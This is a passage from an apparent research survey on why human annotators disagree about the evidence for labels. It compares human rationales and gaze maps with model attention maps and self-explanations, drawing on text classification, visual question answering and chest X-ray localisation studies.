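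In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents apiece, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no upper limit. One chose "entailment", and one chose "contradiction" because the price was in cents. On review, the annotators who chose "entailment" and "contradiction" rejected their own explanations, which left only "neutral". Two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so a rule based on colleagues' approval would have kept it.

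Across the dataset, annotators upheld 1,712 of their explanations and withdrew 221, or about 11%. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50. But the 500 pairs still had 749 labels in total, counting each different label once per pair, so some pairs kept more than one. Mistakes explain part of the disagreement, but a large part remains after review. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the three colleagues accepted raised alpha to 0.69, though some of that rise comes from the rule itself, which discards explanations that only a minority accepts.

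Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the pairs from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the 11% is not a general error rate. The study's annotators were also a narrow group. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists three Chinese master's students in their twenties and a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. A more varied group might have differed more in viewpoint.

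Review is also an imperfect way to identify mistakes. Annotators saw their colleagues' explanations as well as their own, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. Upholding an explanation also shows only that the annotator still endorses it. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) cites psychology research showing that people can be badly wrong about how they reached a judgement.

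Review by fellow annotators still found errors better than a large crowd vote did. Weber-Genzel et al. ranked all the labels from most to least suspect and checked how well each ranking placed the withdrawn labels near the top. Average precision was 46.5% when they ranked by fellow annotators' approval, 32.5% when they ranked by the votes of 100 crowd workers, and 14.7% for a random order. The fellow annotators had the advantage of reading the explanations.

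*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to make review cheaper by having language models write and judge the explanations. Three of the four models wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair, whereas people had used an average of 1.76 labels per pair. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence for a label until someone compares it with explanations for the other labels.

### Disagreement that survives review

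Adding annotators gives a more precise measure of how people split on an item, but it does not remove the ambiguity. An earlier project collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items that had divided people before, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that annotators still disagreed on most of them.

Instructions help when the ambiguity is in the task. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", which could be labelled as a place or an organisation. A guideline can specify which label to use when a city's name stands for a government. The same paper mentions posts containing a reclaimed slur, where the right label depends on who wrote the post. A guideline can't tell annotators who the author is, though giving them information about the author might help.

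Extra information can also create disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 sentence pairs in which the first sentence was a photo caption. Five people judged each pair, and later the same five judged the second sentence against the photo. With the photo, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. One caption mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog, and all five annotators answered "neutral" to the claim that a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photo, two still chose "neutral", two chose "contradiction" and one chose "entailment". Some had focused on whether the man was hunting and others on whether he was posing. When annotators split three to two between two labels, their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6, so they were not just guessing.

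Other studies also attribute more disagreement to interpretation than to error. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), people named the unstated connection between two passages. The study attributes 31% of 300 annotations to inherent ambiguity and 11% to error. Some of the ambiguity arose because annotators emphasised different parts of the passages. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) found that apparent disagreements about what toxic Reddit comments imply were often defensible alternative interpretations.

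Researchers can detect an annotator's lasting viewpoint only by following that person across items. Hong and colleagues did this for four crowd workers who had explained their labels for the same 115 sentence pairs. One worker drew inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. Occasional mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a consistent difference. Demographic background may contribute to it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends clearer instructions for subjective tasks, but where values differ, instructions can produce agreement only by telling some annotators to set their own views aside.

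### Same answer, different reason

The comparison by Hong and colleagues showed that people who agree on a label can still differ in their reasons. Annotators who used the same kind of reasoning, though, usually chose the same label.

Riedler and colleagues found the same looseness within individual annotators. They compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement changed between caption and photo, 850 pairs in all.

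| | Same rationale | Different rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too brief or generic to classify. When annotators kept their label, they changed their reason in 40% of the classified cases. The table therefore shows that a label can stay the same while the evidence for it changes, but it does not measure disagreement between people, because each pair comes from one person looking at two versions of an item. One author sorted the pairs, and a second independently sorted 101 of them and agreed on 89%.

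Annotators may also choose different labels after seeing the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts in the HateXplain collection that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive". The mean IoU between two annotators' highlights was 0.586 when their labels differed and 0.568 when their labels matched, a difference well within chance. If misreading had caused the split, overlap should have been clearly lower between annotators with different labels. These annotators seem to have seen the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. This inference is not conclusive, because some HateXplain workers highlighted words for a label that somebody else had chosen.

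### Two lawyers and the same court cases

Experts also disagree about evidence. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The lawyers predicted whether the court would find a violation of each convention article the applicant invoked, and highlighted the text they based each prediction on. Agreement between their highlights, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 across 76 combinations of case and article and never exceeded 0.56.

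One lawyer marked 485 words on average and the other 373, in cases that averaged 2,764 words. This difference in drawing habits cannot explain the result, because those averages would give a kappa of about 0.85 if the shorter marks had always lain inside the longer ones. Drawing habits still affected models' scores slightly. Each of the six classifiers Xu and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.11 to 0.12 with the lawyer who marked more and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other.

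Xu and colleagues sort the possible causes into two groups. Causes in the data include law that permits several interpretations, unclear summaries of the facts, and missing context. Causes in the annotator include carelessness, personal opinion, and change over time, such as when new judgments alter how lawyers read a case. The team then looked for measurable signs of some of these causes:

- For allegations missing from the court's public database, which are mostly secondary ones, kappa averaged 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the rest.
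- For Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts, it averaged 0.15, compared with 0.26 for other articles.
- Agreement was lower in cases with more paragraphs of facts.
- Where the judges themselves had split, the lawyers agreed more (0.34 compared with 0.22), contrary to what the team expected. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had since become settled.

The team concludes that the main problem was too little information about the allegations. The lawyers had asked which allegation was the main one and which part of an article was at issue. If the diagnosis is right, this fault in the task can be corrected. But the evidence is a set of correlations from two people, and the team did not repeat the annotation with the missing details to see whether agreement rose.

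### When two different reasons are both sufficient

Two annotators label the earlier film review, "The plot is dull and the acting is truly terrible", as negative. One marks only "dull" and the other marks only "terrible", so their IoU is 0, even though either word alone would justify the label.

The two annotators differ because the review contains more evidence than the label requires, and nobody told them how much of it to mark. None of the four sources of disagreement quite fits this case. Neither annotator would withdraw their mark, neither mark contains the other, and the sentence has only one reading. The annotators need not have different viewpoints either, since each might happily have picked the other word.

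Whether either annotator is wrong therefore depends on the question they were asked. Tan compares the wording of different projects' instructions. A fact-checking project asked whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or reject a claim. By that standard, both annotators are right. A sentiment analysis project asked for "ALL words" that reflect the sentiment, which makes both answers incomplete. Another project, on film reviews, asked for the most important words. Under that instruction, the annotators differ in viewpoint, because they disagree about whether bad acting matters more than a dull plot.

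An annotator who marked only words whose individual removal would change the label would mark neither "dull" nor "terrible", because the review is still negative when either word is removed alone. Chiang and Lee's version of this removal rule uses confidence instead, so both words could count.

Real annotations contain similar cases. One of Riedler and colleagues' annotators twice judged the same claim about a girl to be false, but for different reasons. The annotator explained that the girl was playing and not learning a new program when given the caption, and that her parents were not in the picture when given the photo.

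But some reasons can be better than others. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the first sentence says that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the second says that the hunches were unrealistic. Three crowd workers labeled the pair "contradiction". One argued that the author had evidence for the hunches, and another that people who write about a subject usually know something about it. The third wrote only that the text did not call the hunches unrealistic, which is a reason for "neutral". Before accepting a reason, an evaluator has to check that it supports the label.

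Merging the annotators' marks does not solve the problem. If two of three annotators mark "dull" and one marks "terrible", a majority vote keeps only "dull", and a classifier that relied on "terrible" scores 0. If a review offers three sufficient reasons and each annotator picks a different one, a majority vote keeps nothing. Keeping every word that anyone marked avoids this, but then a classifier that relied on one of two good reasons gets an IoU of only 0.5.

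The second premise of the argument for match scores, that each item has one set of evidence, is therefore not true in general. It can hold where annotators differ only through mistakes and drawing habits, because review and clearer instructions can bring their marks into agreement. But an ambiguous item has at least one set of evidence for each reading, and even a single reading can have several sufficient sets. Statistical models that estimate one hidden true annotation rely on the same premise. Before treating a low match score as a fault in the model, an evaluator has to check whether the words in the model's attention map would justify the label on their own.

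## Disagreement among crowd annotators about words and image regions

Agreement about evidence varies widely between datasets, even when the task is similar. Muscato and colleagues report figures for two collections of hate speech rationales, HateXplain (the source of the post about immigration) and HateBRXplain (about 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians).

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
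|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 3 crowd workers | 2 experts |
| Possible labels | 3 | 2 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, rationales | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mean IoU between annotators | 0.35 | 0.67 |

IoU is nearly twice as high in HateBRXplain as in HateXplain, but alpha for rationales is only 0.13 higher. Chance overlap may explain part of this difference. Workers highlighted about a quarter of the words in a HateXplain post, and two people who each mark a quarter of the words at random have an IoU of about 0.14. By a rough calculation, an alpha of 0.62 and an IoU of 0.67 are consistent only if the Brazilian experts marked about half of each comment. Two people who each mark half the words at random have an IoU of about 0.33.

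The HateXplain figure also depends on which highlights a study counts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found IoUs of 0.57 to 0.59 on posts that some annotators labeled "hateful" and others "offensive". The two studies may have handled missing highlights differently. Some posts have highlights from only two of the three annotators, and treating the missing set as empty gives two of the three pairs an IoU of 0.

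The datasets differ in several ways, so these figures cannot isolate a cause. Experts may apply a definition more consistently than crowd workers, although the two human rights lawyers in the study by Xu and colleagues had an average kappa of only 0.24. A third label makes it harder to agree on labels because annotators must also separate hateful posts from offensive ones. It probably affects agreement on words less, since HateXplain workers' highlights overlapped about equally whether or not their labels matched. HateBRXplain also covers only one platform and one topic, while HateXplain mixes posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network.

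### Six demographic groups

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether rationales differ with the annotator's age and ethnicity. They recruited Black, Latino and white annotators through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and divided each ethnic group into people under 36 and over 37. They excluded people who failed an attention check or whose survey answers contradicted their recruitment profile, which left 744 annotators. Each annotator labeled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported each label. Every item received one annotation from each of the six groups.

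The team compared rationales only where all six annotators had chosen the same label. The last column of the table shows F1 corrected for chance. This correction uses the formula that links F1 to kappa and the average share of words marked in each dataset (30% to 33%).

| Dataset | Task | Items with the same label | Token F1 between groups | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Sentiment of customer reviews | 209 of 480 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.41–0.52 |
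| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 152 of 263 | 0.52–0.64 | 0.32–0.49 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 161 of 500 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.12–0.28 |

Annotators agreed less on the common-sense questions than on the reviews. Chiang and Lee had found the opposite, perhaps because their hand-picked workers already knew the correct answer. Jakobsen and colleagues give an example of how annotators can choose the same answer for different reasons. When asked where one would find people standing in a line outside, annotators may all answer "bus depot", but some because of "people standing" and others because of "a line outside".

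Differences between the groups were small. When the team compared each group's marks with those of randomly chosen other groups, the average F1 ranged from 0.54 for young Black annotators to 0.58 for both white groups. Each group supplied only one annotation per item, so the data cannot show whether two people from the same group agree more than two people from different groups. The differences might come from marking habits, such as one group tending to mark more words.

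Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on the three tasks and compared their attention maps with each group's rationales. They made the maps both by combining attention weights across layers and by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the input words. Overall, the models matched older or white annotators best. On the two sentiment tasks, the LRP maps matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on film reviews, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. On the common-sense questions, the groups differed little. Larger models did not have smaller gaps between groups, and when the maps came from combined attention weights, larger models matched people's rationales less well than smaller ones did.

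With LRP, the average token F1 across the 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, almost a fifth of the score. But picking 30% of the words at random would also give an F1 of about 0.30, so the LRP maps match people hardly better than chance. A better match with one group is therefore weak evidence that a model shares that group's reasons. The 16 results are also not independent, because the team scored every model against the same human marks.

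Even a small gap between groups matters when the pool of annotators is unbalanced. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.32 against one group and 0.27 against another. If the first group supplies 80% of the annotations, the average score is 0.31, and if it supplies 20%, the score is 0.28. That difference of 0.03 could change the same model's place in a ranking.

A majority vote makes the imbalance worse. If a group makes up 20% of the pool and each item goes to three annotators at random, only about 10% of items get two or more annotators from that group. Words that only members of this group would mark are therefore left out of the reference annotation for the other 90% of items.

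### Sexism and other contested concepts

Individuals can differ far more than these group averages do. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a dataset in which six people judged whether each tweet was sexist. Among the 348 annotators of English tweets, the share of tweets a person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%, with a mean of 42%. Each judged about 57 tweets, so chance alone would usually put a typical annotator between about 29% and 55%. Different groups saw different tweets, and some people may have been careless, but such a wide range suggests that people also set different thresholds for sexism.

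Annotators disagree more when the categories are finer. *Explaining Matters* (2025) examines data in which all three annotators chose the same category of sexism in about 15% of cases on average. For "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice", all three chose different categories in 86% of cases.

Annotators with relevant training also disagree. *ConvAbuse* (2021) had annotators with a background in gender studies label abuse of chatbots, and their alpha for sexism was 0.63. Some of them considered all sexual harassment sexist because they saw it as rooted in misogyny, but only about 22% of the examples labelled as sexual harassment were also labelled sexist. They disagreed about what "sexist" means, so asking them to take more care would not remove the disagreement.

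These figures all concern labels, but disagreement about labels also limits what rationales can show, because a person who does not find a tweet sexist has no evidence of sexism to mark. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues argue that overlap with human rationales is therefore more useful for some tasks than for others. It can help a user decide whether to accept a spellchecker's correction, but a content moderator can learn little from it about a concept as contested as sexism.

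They also object that the usual scores give every word equal weight. A good rationale for labelling "women are terrible drivers" as sexist consists of "women" and "terrible drivers", because the sentence generalises about women. A map that highlights only "terrible drivers" leaves out the word that makes the sentence sexist, but it still has an IoU of 0.67 and a token F1 of 0.80.

People also disagree when they are asked to judge a model's highlights. Muscato and colleagues had five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rate a model's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts, and agreement was low. One post said that girls who join the Boy Scouts had better bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model had highlighted seven words, including "joining", "bring", "real" and "women". Two people rated the plausibility of these highlights 4 out of 5, and the others rated it 3, 2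 and 1. The post's view of women is implied, so readers have to decide which words convey it.

### Models that mark their own evidence

Language models that follow instructions can also produce self-explanations, in which the model lists words from the text as evidence for its answer. Brandl and Eberle's *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* compared the self-explanations of Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral with human rationales, using only items that the models had classified correctly.

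| Task | Agreement between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | 0.32–0.49 (the chance-corrected SST-2 figures above) | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles | IoU 0.73, two annotators | 0.12–0.48 |
| Evidence for or against climate claims | Kappa 0.36, three annotators | 0.12–0.24 |

On film reviews, the models seem to match people at least as well as people match one another, but the comparison favours the models. For one set of reviews, from Jakobsen and colleagues, Brandl and Eberle merged the marks of about eight people per sentence by majority vote. Merging removes many individual quirks, so the merged marks are easier to match than a single person's. The models had probably also seen these widely used reviews in training, and perhaps human rationales for them.

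On forced labour, people agreed with each other much better than the models agreed with them. If the annotators' IoU of 0.73 counts words, it corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, and kappa would be only slightly lower because the articles average more than 900 words. The models agreed most with people on excessive overtime and on physical or sexual violence, which have obvious keywords such as "hours" and "violence". Their kappa was only 0.12 to 0.17 on abuse of vulnerability, which readers often have to infer from the circumstances.

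In the forced labour articles, people more often marked words that told a victim's story, such as a girl describing her boss, while the models marked more figures, places and organisations. Brandl and Eberle found that hiding the words in the models' self-explanations reduced the models' preference for the correct answer at least as much as hiding the words people had marked. A self-explanation can therefore differ from the human rationale and still include words that affect the model's answer.

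### Uncovering a blurred image

The best-known comparison for images is *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which studied which parts of a picture people use to answer a question about it. Eye tracking was too expensive on a large scale, so the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers a blurred picture with a question. Workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed, and the rubbed areas became the human attention map.

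The team tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking new people to answer the questions using the partly sharpened pictures. When the original workers had seen only the blurred picture and the question, the new people answered 75.2% correctly. Some of these workers had stopped too early, for instance after finding two of the three players they were supposed to count. Giving workers the correct answer as well raised the figure to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% for fully sharp pictures. Also giving them the sharp original lowered it to 71.2%. The team chose the second version and collected maps for almost 60,000 picture-question pairs, which form the VQA-HAT dataset.

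To measure agreement, Das and colleagues collected three human attention maps for each of 1,374 question-image pairs. They reduced each map to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by attention and calculated the rank correlation between maps.

| Map compared with a person's map | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Map from a model that predicts where people look when viewing freely | 0.497 |
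| Artificial map centred on the middle of the picture | 0.458 |
| Attention map of the best question-answering model | 0.264 |

The model in the second row was never given the questions, yet it matched human attention almost twice as well as the best question-answering model did. Das and colleagues concluded that question-answering models did not seem to attend to the same image regions as people.

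The third row suggests that the result may also reflect people's tendency to look near the middle of the picture, perhaps because question writers often asked about prominent objects there. The free-viewing map also mostly marked the centre, and its correlation with the artificial centre map was 0.877. When the team removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map, the free-viewing map's score fell to −0.063 and the best question-answering model's fell to 0.114. This reversed their order, so most of the free-viewing map's score came from its focus on the centre.

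This correction is severe because it keeps only the cases in which people avoided the centre of the image. Any map that favours the centre will do badly on these cases, even if it also contains useful information about the image.

### Newer models on the same pictures

Two studies from 2025 tested vision-language models, which produce text from images and text, on VQA-HAT. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports rank correlations of about −0.20 for two versions of LLaVA, with an IoU of about 0.01. If these figures are taken at face value, the models tended to focus on parts of the image that people did not.

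*GLIMPSE* (2025) disputes that reading and blames the earlier study's method of extracting maps, which favoured small scattered patches. *GLIMPSE* applied several methods to one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and compared each resulting map with the average of maps from at least three people.

| Method | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Attention and gradients combined, all layers | −0.153 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.015 |
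| Grad-CAM | 0.020 |
| Attention and gradients combined, last 12 layers | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE, which weights layers, words and attention components | 0.250 |

Every row uses the same model and pictures, so the whole range from −0.15 to 0.25 comes from the choice of method. Despite nine years of progress in answering questions about pictures, the best result is about the same as the 0.264 from 2016. The comparison is loose because the newer study used only open-ended questions and averaged the human maps.

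The model could also answer correctly when the match was low. When people were asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, they sharpened the player, while the map for Qwen2.5-VL highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court, and the surface seems to be better evidence for that than the player.

### Eye tracking and the pull of the centre

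*Attend to Anything* (2026) merges existing eye-tracking datasets into a much larger one, with more than 1.75 million records of where people looked in photographs, web pages, films and other material. Some people viewed the material freely and others had a task.

Smaller studies show differences between individuals more clearly. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The table gives average rank correlations with an individual student's gaze, before and after statistically removing the general tendency to look at the centre.

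| Map | Describing the scene | Same, centre removed | Following a person's attention | Same, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student's gaze | 0.248 | 0.203 | 0.272 | 0.237 |
| Average gaze on all the other pictures | 0.233 | −0.005 | 0.203 | −0.005 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.218 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 0.234 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.207 | 0.129 |

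Agreement between students is far below the 0.623 found in VQA-HAT, at least partly because the tasks differed. VQA-HAT workers marked what they needed for one question with a known answer, whereas these students could choose what to describe, and their eyes also wandered as they explored the picture.

When students described the scene, a map of the average gaze on other pictures reached 94% of the agreement between two students, without using anything in the picture being described. Molmo, a vision-language model, scored almost the same. The two differed clearly only after Christian and colleagues corrected the scores with partial correlation, which discounts the centre of the picture. The average map's score then dropped to zero, while Molmo kept most of its score and Qwen3.5 lost more than half. This correction is gentler than the filter used for VQA-HAT because it doesn't discard any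 pictures.

The scores for the two vision-language models also depend on which attention weights the team chose. Molmo computes 784 sets of attention weights, and the team used the set that best matched human gaze, then checked that choice on held-out pictures. The result shows that some of Molmo's attention weights track human gaze, but not that its description depends on those weights.

Attention maps that look nothing like human ones can also score well on rank correlation. The team trained four small captioning models, and the two that matched gaze best by this measure spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 image patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation uses only the order of the patches, so tiny differences in a nearly flat map count as much as sharp peaks.

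Models do better when researchers ask them where to look. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used 4,887 photographs that ten people had searched for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had studied for a memory test. Zhang gave Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 similar instructions and had them point to the places they would examine. The table gives the correlation between the models' points and people's combined gaze for the same task.

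| Task | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 | Model trained on these gaze data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Studying the scene | 0.48 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.59 |

These figures are not comparable with the students' 0.25, because combining ten people's gaze smooths out individual differences. The first row mostly shows that people and models can both find the object. The second is more informative, since a model has to predict where a missing bottle would usually be. The correlation also depended on the instructions people were given. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.22 when Zhang compared the models' search points with the gaze of people told to study the same scenes.

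People looked towards the centre of the image in both tasks, but the models favoured the centre only when the task was to study the scene. Part of the remaining mismatch between people and models in the search task may therefore come from how people viewed the images, such as starting each trial by looking at a dot in the centre.

Zhang also built maps from the models' attention weights, using layers chosen on 54 other pictures. These maps matched people less well than the points did. A model's answer about where to look and its attention weights are therefore different kinds of evidence, and a high match score for one does not imply a high score for the other.

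## Disagreement among radiologists about where a finding lies

Radiologists' marks might vary less than those of crowd workers, since radiologists train for years on one kind of image. Testing this requires at least two independent annotations of the same X-ray, which many collections lack. ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, has 984 boxes around findings, but Qiu points out that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding. These boxes cannot show whether a second radiologist would have drawn a similar one.

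### Two sets of outlines for the same X-rays

For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, two radiologists created the reference annotations for CheXlocalize, the set of chest X-rays with hand-drawn outlines, by outlining ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Saporta and colleagues scored these three radiologists' annotations against the reference annotations, the same way they scored attention maps, and called the result the human benchmark.

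Both groups knew which findings each X-ray contained, so the benchmark doesn't measure disagreement about whether a finding is present. Saporta and colleagues also excluded pneumonia because they regard it as a clinical rather than a radiological diagnosis.

They tested seven ways of making attention maps. Grad-CAM, applied to DenseNet-121, a common type of image classifier, generally did best, so they compared its maps with the benchmark. For the main comparison they used only cases where the map, the benchmark and the reference all marked the finding, so that the classifier's wrong labels would not lower a map's score. The table gives some results from the study's July 2022 preprint. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material.

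| Finding | Grad-CAM's IoU, relative to the radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate, relative to the radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 26.6% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Consolidation | 56.1% higher | Not significantly higher |
| Atelectasis | Significantly higher | Not significantly higher |

Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the second group of radiologists on five of the ten findings and a higher one on two, consolidation and atelectasis. Its hit rate was significantly lower on seven findings and higher on none. If the heat maps had located those two findings better than the radiologists did, their hit rates should have been higher too. More likely, the coarse maps happened to match the size of the reference outlines better than the second group's outlines did.

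Two of the study's examples show how far the measures can differ. A map for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) counts as a hit because its peak falls inside the reference outline, even though its IoU with that outline is only 0.078. A benchmark radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682 but counts as a miss because the representative point falls outside the reference.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. The maps' scores were among the lowest for tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357, although the classifier detected these devices very well. Saporta and colleagues note that a poor score could come from either the classifier or the method that produced the map.

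### A model that matches the reference better than radiologists do

In *CheXseg*, Gadgil, Endo and colleagues (2021) trained a model specifically to outline findings in X-rays from CheXpert, the collection that CheXlocalize draws on. The model learned from both radiologists' outlines and Grad-CAM maps. On 500 test X-rays, its mean IoU was 0.270, compared with 0.246 for a model trained only on radiologists' outlines and 0.156 for the best model trained only on attention maps.

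Gadgil and colleagues report that CheXseg closed 57.2% of the gap between the last of these models and the radiologists, which implies that the radiologists' mean IoU was only about 0.36. CheXseg's IoU was 156% higher than theirs for atelectasis, 70% higher for airspace opacity (hazy or white areas in the lung) and 30% higher for pleural effusion. The radiologists did better on the other seven findings.

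The model may have outscored the benchmark radiologists on those three because it could learn the reference radiologists' drawing habits. It trained on outlines from as many as 200 X-rays, and Qiu describes two radiologists outlining both the validation and the test images of CheXpert. If the same two people drew the training outlines and the reference outlines, the model could learn how far they extended an outline into hazy tissue. The benchmark radiologists had no such examples. A model can therefore score above the human benchmark without being better than radiologists at finding disease.

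### Asking language models to point

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, used CheXlocalize to test language models that accept images. They laid a grid of 64 cells over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer usually counted as a hit if at least half the cell lay inside the reference outline. They compared the results with Saporta and colleagues' published hit rates for nine of the ten findings, leaving out support devices.

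| Source of the location | Mean hit rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

Newer versions have replaced these models, so the table does not show what current ones can do. The results for single findings are still useful because they show how a model can score well without detailed analysis of the image. GPT-4 hit the target in 92.3% of cases of a widened central chest, compared with 81.8% for Grad-CAM. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 hit the target in 89.1% of cases, compared with 72.0% for the generally stronger GPT-5.

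When asked about an enlarged heart, GPT-4 consistently chose cells near the middle of the image, where the heart usually is. It also chose a central cell for oedema (fluid in the lungs), and often marked the heart instead of the lungs. GPT-5 spread its answers over the lungs and did much better on oedema. MedGemma was the most extreme case, choosing one of the same two cells 96.7% of the time when random variation in its output was turned off.

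The random baseline, like the randomly placed copies described earlier, does not correct for this habit. Gosai and colleagues had a radiologist review the misses on frontal X-rays. The radiologist judged 6.3% of GPT-5's answers anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's and 29.9% of MedGemma's. In one case, both GPT models placed a collapsed lung in the shoulder.

### Tight outlines and generous outlines

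Qiu used the two sets of CheXlocalize outlines to find out how much of the radiologists' agreement with one another reflects position. Both groups had marked 1,294 of the same findings, counting each finding on each X-ray separately. The benchmark radiologists' mask, meaning the area inside their outlines, was typically 0.68 times the size of the reference mask, and it was larger in only 14.7% of cases. The median benchmark mask covered 11.5% of the image, and the median reference mask covered 19.4%.

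This is a difference in drawing habits, although both groups had the same instructions. The reference radiologists had 18 and 27 years of experience, while the other three, certified in Vietnam, had 9, 10 and 18. Five people are too few to show whether experience, training or personal habit caused the difference. The data also cannot show how well the radiologists within each group agreed, because each group contributed a single set of final masks.

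If a mask is 0.68 times the size of the reference, their IoU can be at most 0.68, even when the mask lies entirely inside the reference. The radiologists' mean IoU in the CheXseg study was about half that. If their masks differed in size by a similar amount, they must also have disagreed about the position or shape of findings.

Qiu then gave the radiologists the same test as the models, using the three position controls described earlier. The test works on boxes, so Qiu first drew a box around each marked area. A box passed if its IoU with the other group's box was at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. For each finding, Qiu counted a win if the original boxes passed significantly more often than the best control.

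| Boxes under test | Scored against | Findings on which they beat their control |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark radiologists | Reference | 7 of 8 |
| Reference radiologists | Benchmark | 4 of 8 |
| Class activation maps | Reference | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | Reference | 3 of 10 |
| PACE | Reference | 4 of 9 |

Class activation maps are an earlier method related to Grad-CAM. PACE, Qiu's own method, multiplies a class activation map by a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with 1,000 others. The totals in the last column vary because Qiu dropped any finding on which the control scored near the maximum.

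The first two rows compare the same two sets of outlines and differ only in which group Qiu treated as the prediction and which as the target.

### Why swapping the two groups changes the result

Suppose two radiologists mark the same finding on an image, simplified here to a strip 10 units long. One marks the stretch from 2 to 4, and the other marks the stretch from 0 to 6.

1. The marks share 2 units and together cover 6, so their IoU is 0.33. This is the same whichever mark is the prediction.
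2. If the narrow mark is the prediction, the control is a 2-unit copy at a random position. The copy can start anywhere from 0 to 8. In about 66% of those positions, its IoU with the wide mark is at least 0.1.
3. If the wide mark is the prediction, the control is a 6-unit copy. It can start only between 0 and 4 without leaving the strip, so it has less room to move away from the target. Its IoU with the narrow mark is at least 0.1 in about 82% of positions.
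4. The radiologists' agreement is the same in both directions, but the control passes more often when the wide mark is the prediction. It is then harder for the radiologists to beat.

According to Qiu, the number of findings drops from seven to four because a copy of a tight box is a weak control, while a copy of a generous box often still overlaps the target. Qiu considers neither direction more correct.

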